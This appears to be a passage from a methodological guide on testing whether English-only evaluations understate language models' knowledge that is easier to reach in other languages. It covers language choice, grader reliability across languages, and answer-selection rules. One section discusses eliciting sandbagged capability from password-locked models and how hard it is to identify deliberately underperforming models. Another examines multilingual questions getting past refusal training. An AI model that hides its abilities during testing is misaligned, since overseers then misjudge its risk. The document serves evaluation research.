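Russian is a good first choice because it has a large technical literature in a different script and leading models handle it well. German would be a useful second language because it also has a large technical literature but shares the Latin alphabet with English. If script is the main barrier, the excess should be clearly larger in Russian than in German. For a model trained mainly on Chinese text, testers should also include Chinese.

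Choosing languages that suit the question works better than trying each language on a fixed list once. Diskind and colleagues tested this with English questions about facts tied to one language. At least one attempt was right for 75.0% of the questions when the model made repeated attempts in English, 78.6% when it used a fixed list of languages, and 83.9% when it chose languages by each fact's origin. Most of the improvement over English therefore came from choosing suitable languages.

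### Prompting or fine-tuning

A tester might be able to recover the missing answers in English with better elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on examples of the task done correctly as the most widely adopted approach.

The evidence comes mainly from models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the hidden ability in full. Reinforcement learning often worked too when testers could grade answers but had no demonstrations. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, found that prompting could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, only further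 training worked for the models that hid their ability most robustly.

In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model, while demonstrations of other tasks did not. But training sometimes also improved models that were not hiding any ability, and the team trying to identify the underperforming models classified only two of five correctly even when it could train them. An improvement after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about why a model did badly before.

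These results may not carry over to language-dependent recall. A password-locked model has learned to suppress answers it could otherwise give, and one demonstration may be enough to stop the suppression. But if a model has tied a fact to a Russian name, examples about other facts may do little to connect that name with its English spelling. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of thinking about original names and saw only small gains.

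To check whether format or willingness explains why a model answers more questions in language X than in English, testers can fine-tune one copy of the model on about twenty demonstrations in English and another on the same number in X. The demonstrations must come from different documents than the test questions, or the training might teach the model the facts it is supposed to recall. If the copy trained in English then answers nearly everything that the other copy answers in X, testers can fine-tune in English and save the cost of translation. If the gap remains, format and willingness were probably not the cause.

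Evaluators should try prompting before fine-tuning because it costs less and works on models whose developers don't allow fine-tuning. A developer deciding whether to release a model should do both.

### Choosing one answer from several

In the worked example, the model can answer 69 questions in one language or the other, but only someone with the answer key can get all 69 right. A user who sees both answers and picks one at random will get the 39 that are right in both languages and, on average, half of the other 30, for a total of 54. That is worse than always trusting X, which gives 58.

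Testers should therefore report two scores. The count with an answer key, 69, measures what the model can produce, and is the relevant score if an attacker can check the answers. The other score uses a rule fixed before testers see any results, such as "use the answer in the language the fact probably comes from".

Majority voting is a natural rule when there are many attempts, but it can discard an answer that appears in only one language. Diskind and colleagues also tried a rule that gives minority answers more weight. Across a fixed list of languages, it scored 54.0% on facts tied to one language, compared with 53.4% for majority voting, a difference within the margin of error. Majority voting scored slightly higher on more widely known facts.

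### Checking the grader in each language

With hundreds of questions and several attempts at each, most testers will use another model to grade the answers. That grader may be less reliable in X than in English. Vij and colleagues found that an automatic grader's marks differed from those of human annotators on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or fewer in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a response opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the grader marked it as acceptable.

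Grading errors can distort the comparison, even though short factual answers are easier to grade than the safety of a long reply. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research papers, cites evidence that GPT-4 tended to grade too generously, especially in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. In the worked example, a grader that accepted a tenth of the wrong answers in X would raise the model's score there from 58 to 62, and the excess due to language from 7 questions to about 10. $K$ would hardly change, because the same errors would also raise the neutral score in X.

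Writing the grader's instructions in X isn't a reliable solution. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected over a million scores from four open models across 27 languages. Switching the instructions from English to the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale, but lowered the average Aya Expanse gave the same texts by 0.32. Gemma had been unusually harsh with the English instructions, which probably explains part of its rise. The models were rating quality rather than checking facts, but the result is a good reason to test each combination of grader, instructions and language.

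Researchers often don't check the grader. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined 33 papers that used a model as a grader in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight reported no check of the grader. Another used a grader in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where the grader was least likely to be wrong.

A small check spread over many languages is also weak evidence of a grader's accuracy in any one of them. Diskind and colleagues checked 100 of their grader's decisions by hand and found them correct. If these were spread evenly over all 17 languages, there were about six per language, and six correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as 39%. Checking 100 decisions in a single language and finding no errors would put the error rate for that language below 3%.

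Bilingual reviewers should grade at least 100 answers in each language without seeing the automatic marks. They should also grade every answer to any question marked right in one language and wrong in the other, since the comparison depends on those. The automatic grader should have the reference answer in both languages, with accepted spellings and units. When answers are numbers, a simple program can do most of the grading.

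### What each result would mean

Testers should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter. Three questions in a hundred might be reasonable for a model well below a risk threshold, and one in a hundred for a model just under it.

It would be strong evidence that English tests understate ability if a mix of attempts in English and X clearly beat the same number of attempts in English alone, including reworded ones. The advantage should survive fine-tuning in English, and most of the extra correct answers should be to questions drawn from sources in X. A developer could then reasonably repeat the test on a small, private set of dangerous questions, because the harmless version can only show how a model handles technical facts missing from English sources, not how much dangerous knowledge is missing from them.

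If English is close to the ceiling, the excess should be near zero, or should disappear once the English question includes the original name or the model has seen a few demonstrations. $K$ could still be positive, because better access to some facts might only offset the loss of proficiency. A non-significant result wouldn't be enough to show that English is close to the ceiling. To rule out an excess of three points, a tester would need at least 800 questions if the answers varied as much as in the worked example, though averaging several attempts at each question would reduce that number.

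Testing the view that language mainly weakens safeguards takes an extra experiment, since models rarely refuse questions about tractors. Researchers could train a copy of an open model to refuse them, using mostly English examples as developers do in safety training. Suppose this copy refuses 90% of the X-sourced questions in English and 60% in X, while the original model still gets 50 right in English and 58 in X. If refusals don't depend on whether the model knows the answer, the copy gets 5 right in English and about 23 in X. The lower refusal rate alone would raise the number from 5 to 20, so it accounts for 15 of the 18 extra answers, and better recall accounts for the other 3. In that case, weaker safeguards would be the larger problem, although the English test would also have missed some ability.

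Results could differ between models and languages, so an average over all of them would be hard to interpret. The Forum recommends reporting results by language, script and elicitation method, along with how often graders disagreed.

### Where to start with little money

A tester who can't afford new questions can start with the ones a model failed on an existing English test, since only those can reveal ability that the test missed. The tester asks each question again in English, then once more with an instruction to consider which language the fact probably comes from, translate the question into that language, answer it and translate the answer back. Because the model does the translating, this second step adds only one more attempt per question.

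This prompt worked fairly well for Diskind and colleagues. On English questions about facts tied to one language, the model answered correctly on a single attempt 56.2% of the time with the prompt, compared with 49.2% when it thought in English. On more widely known facts, the scores were 75.5% and 72.6%.

If the prompt recovers no more answers than asking again in English, that is only mild evidence that the test missed little, because an exam written in English may contain few facts that are easier to recall in another language. If it recovers noticeably more, evaluators should next pay a Russian-speaking engineer to spend a few days writing questions from Russian manuals. This would reveal more than translating the whole English exam into a dozen languages, at a lower cost.
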